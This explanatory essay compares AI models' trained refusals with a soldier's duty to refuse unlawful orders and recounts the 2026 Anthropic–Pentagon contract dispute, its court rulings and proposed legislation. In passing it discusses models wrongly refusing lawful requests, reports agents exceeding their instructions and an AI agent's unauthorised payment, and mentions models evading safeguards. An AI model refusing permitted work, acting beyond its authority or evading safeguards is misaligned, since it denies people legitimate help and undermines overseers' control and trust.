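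A soldier must obey lawful orders, and American military law presumes that an order is lawful. But a soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners. When a court-martial tried Lieutenant William Calley for killing civilians in 1968 in the Vietnamese village of My Lai, Calley said he had followed his captain's orders. The judge told the jury that this was no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known the orders were unlawful, and the jury convicted him. But soldiers who merely think a lawful strike is cruel still have to take part, and they can go to prison if they refuse.

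### What a trained refusal resembles

Developers train models like Claude to decline some requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. National security users have separate models, called Claude Gov.

A trained refusal is a little like a soldier's, because it happens on the spot and depends on how the model interprets the request. But a soldier's duty to refuse comes from the law, and a soldier who gets it wrong answers to a court. The company chooses what its model will refuse, usually before it knows who will ask or why, and may include legal requests. That makes a trained refusal closer to a contractor's limit on its work, except that the customer can't read it in the contract. Legally, it is probably just a design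 feature, like the missile's arming mechanism, although nobody can list in advance every case that will trigger it.

Wrong refusals could outnumber right ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is manifestly unlawful, and a model refuses 99 per cent of unlawful requests but also 1 per cent of lawful ones. It would wrongly refuse about 100 lawful requests for every unlawful one it stopped. Officers would soon learn to rephrase their requests, or would demand a model that never refuses. The military could reduce the harm by having the software send refused requests to a duty lawyer, who could approve the lawful ones within minutes.

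A contract for "all lawful uses" allows a model that refuses manifestly unlawful orders, since it gives the military no right to unlawful uses. The Pentagon could even write such refusals into its specification and test how often the model gets them wrong. However, a soldier's refusal matters most when the soldier's superiors are breaking the law, and superiors who control an AI's specification could have its refusals removed. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a scenario in which a president orders AI agents to kill an election rival. A refusal that the president's own officials could switch off would not save the rival, so a supplier or a statute would have to keep the refusal in place.

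### The contract and its two exclusions

The 2026 dispute was formally about contract terms rather than trained refusals. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of how it began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a two-year agreement with it in July 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

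Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits. It could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not read the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitoring software recorded. The limits also did not restrict Maven as long as a person chose each target, and they did not protect foreigners from surveillance.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform for military and civilian staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

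On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that Anthropic called the question routine, while Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to the use. Six days after the raid, the Pentagon's new AI strategy made "any lawful use" terms a general requirement.

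### The ultimatum and the war

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a company out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands* (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026) quotes his reply that the threats were contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security.

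On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

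The bombing of Iran began the next day, and a week later the military was still using Claude to help identify targets. The president's order permitted this during the phase-out period.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, but in April news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

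### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March. They have ended differently so far.

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress first passed in 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
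| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law is aimed at covert, hostile acts | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Ruling | Set the designation aside on 27 August | Upheld the designation on 25 September, by 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had dropped its main technical argument. Michael had written in March that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The evidence showed that it could not, because a copy of Claude on a military system does not change, Anthropic cannot reach it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin held that this was mostly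 a reaction to the company's public statements.

The majority in Washington focused on future versions instead. It answered the argument that Anthropic has no kill switch by saying that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority reasoned that the military will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one through training. It counted that as manipulation, however noble the company's intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts, and that honestly enforcing a contract's restrictions was neither.

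The majority's reading could make nearly any supplier that trains its own model a supply-chain risk, because training always shapes what a model will and won't do. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what they may do. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

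By late November the full court had not decided whether to take the case, though Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. So at the start of December the designation under the 2018 law still stands, and the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work on them. Even a complete win would not restore Anthropic's place there, because the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, as Lin accepted.

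### The case for the Pentagon

A commander who plans an operation around software needs to know that it will work. Michael said on a podcast that the question about Venezuela had made him wonder what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next operation and left American forces at risk. Claude was then the only model cleared for classified work, so the Pentagon had no replacement. Michael also said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but to an officer with missiles on the way, having to call the company would give it a veto over the operation.

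Suppliers have restricted how their technology is used during a war before. In February 2023 SpaceX's president said the company had acted to limit Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service for controlling drones.

The Pentagon also has a democratic argument. Voters elect the president and the Congress that writes the laws binding the armed forces, but they did not elect Amodei. If every supplier could add its own moral limits, the rules for American forces would depend on which company had won the contract. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but objects to a supplier staying in a critical system while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

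This is a strong argument against depending on one supplier with a right of veto, but a weaker one for the designation. Michael's own remedy was to have several suppliers on the same terms, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight. Once a headquarters can switch to another model, one company's exclusions restrict it much less. The worry about values hidden in a new version applies to all eight suppliers, so the answer is better testing of every supplier's models.

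A limit of "any lawful use" is also only as strict as the law and the lawyers who interpret it. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve weapons that choose their own targets, and under its 2023 version Michael's office is one of several that must approve them. Hegseth had dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025.

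### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons is mostly technical. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the company based its limits on what it knew about how its models fail. Evidence from simulations and agents that exceeded their instructions supports that caution.

However, a warning would have met this concern. If a manufacturer knows that its helicopter is dangerous in icy weather, it tells the army, and the army decides whether to fly. Suppliers already have a reason to give such warnings, because the *Boyle* defence depends on them. The Pentagon has good reason to listen to a maker that knows its product, but that knowledge alone does not give the maker the final decision.

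The argument about surveillance is different because Claude might work too well, so no test of its reliability would settle it. American agencies can buy location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. An AI model could combine the records of millions of people, far too many for a few analysts to read, into a profile of each person. Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for this, so surveillance could be lawful and still be an abuse.

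Anthropic also claims a seller's ordinary freedom to decline some work, just as a guard company may decline to run a prison without becoming an enemy of the state. It did not try to stop the Pentagon from buying elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. The two limits had been in force for about two years with no sign that they worried the Pentagon.

The weakness is that a company can change its mind. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use during the negotiations. A future chief executive could give up the last two, and the public would have no say in that either.

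### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI eventually reached a deal similar to Anthropic's, according to Ma, and the Pentagon also brought xAI into classified work. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was writing as a competitor on the day the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, so his verdict deserves some caution. A technical safeguard can be stronger than a contractual promise if it blocks a forbidden use and the customer cannot remove it, but it is weaker if the customer controls it. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March over domestic surveillance and lethal autonomy, saying the limits had deserved more deliberation.

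*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in May 2026 SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle agreed to deploy their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". That phrase contains no exclusions like Anthropic's two, though it leaves open whether a supplier may train its model to refuse some requests.

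So Anthropic's limits stopped applying wherever the Pentagon used another company's model. The main problem with using a seller's contract terms as regulation is that they bind only one customer's use of one product, and the customer can escape them by switching. Contract terms work much better when the buyer wants them, as when the State Department required its security firms to join the industry association. Anthropic was trying to regulate its own customer, which had other suppliers and the power to punish it.

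### A product that must work and a supplier that must be trusted

Both sides switched between weapons rules and contractor rules, often within the same argument. The Pentagon treated Claude as equipment when it said that a supplier should not ask how the military uses its product. But it treated Anthropic as an unreliable subordinate when it complained of hostility in the press and lost trust. Under weapons rules, a shell manufacturer's attitude does not matter as long as its shells pass inspection. The designation also covered both possibilities, since the April 2026 order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), contains the phrase "AI goods or services".

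Anthropic did much the same. It described Claude as a finished product when it told the courts that a deployed model is fixed and outside its control. It acted as a contractor with moral objections when it refused terms that contradicted its "deeply held values". It also trains its models to follow human values, which is part of what the Pentagon feared.

The dispute is easier to handle if officials separate these issues. They should use testing and legal review to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, and Anthropic's test results should be part of the evidence. If reviewers agreed with the company, they would exclude that use themselves, and the exclusion would apply to every model with the same fault. Contractor rules should govern whether Anthropic has to take part in surveillance it thinks is wrong. The company could decline the work, and the Pentagon could end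 the contract after a fair notice period and hire someone else.

The supply-chain laws suit neither purpose well. Congress passed Section 3252 because it feared counterfeit parts and malicious code. When the government bars a contractor, it normally has to give notice and a chance to reply. Section 3252 replaces those steps with other safeguards, such as explaining to Congress why milder measures would not work. The Pentagon used the law in a disagreement with a contractor, and Lin found that it had skipped that explanation.

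Neither the rules for contractors nor the rules for weapons determine whether the government should use AI to surveil Americans at all. Weapons reviewers do not consider that question, and a contractor that declines the work only leaves it to a competitor.

### Leaving it to Congress

A third answer is that elected legislators should set the limits, as they did when they barred contractors from interrogation. During the February dispute, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called for binding rules on national security AI. A statute would apply to every supplier and remain in force when models change. It would also answer the objection that Anthropic's terms are undemocratic.

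In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent describes an 18-page bill that would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. The defence secretary would have 180 days to issue rules requiring these companies to:

- describe their security practices and who has access to their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves;
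- report national security incidents, such as theft of the weights, within 72 hours of discovery;
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that the problem is material;
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete.

The information would include cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted autonomously without being prompted. These are contractor rules, and they are useful because the Pentagon now learns much of this only when a company chooses to tell it. But the deadlines start when the company discovers the problem. OpenAI took until September to find an unauthorised payment that one of its agents had made in June, so a seven-day limit would not have revealed that case any sooner.

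The bill would not have settled the Anthropic dispute, because it requires companies to report to the Pentagon but does not set rules for what the Pentagon may do with their models. It might still have calmed the argument a little, since Michael would have had less reason to fear a hidden switch if Anthropic had already been certifying every 90 days who could alter Claude.

Provisions already in force do not decide the matter either. The annual defence authorisation acts, which set much of American military policy, include some on AI. A 2023 provision requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09, and a 2024 provision states that AI should not weaken the principle that humans carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This year's defence bill does not define "human judgement", so Anthropic and the Pentagon could both claim to comply.

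Congress could pass more specific laws. It could require a warrant before an agency uses AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased data, and bar the military from letting language models launch attacks until the models pass a set test. Michael would have the uniform terms he wanted, and Anthropic would have little need for its exclusions. But Congress is slow and often does not act at all. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying Americans' data without a warrant, but the Senate never passed it. Legislators would also need to know how the military uses AI on classified networks, and the October bill would not require the Pentagon to tell them.
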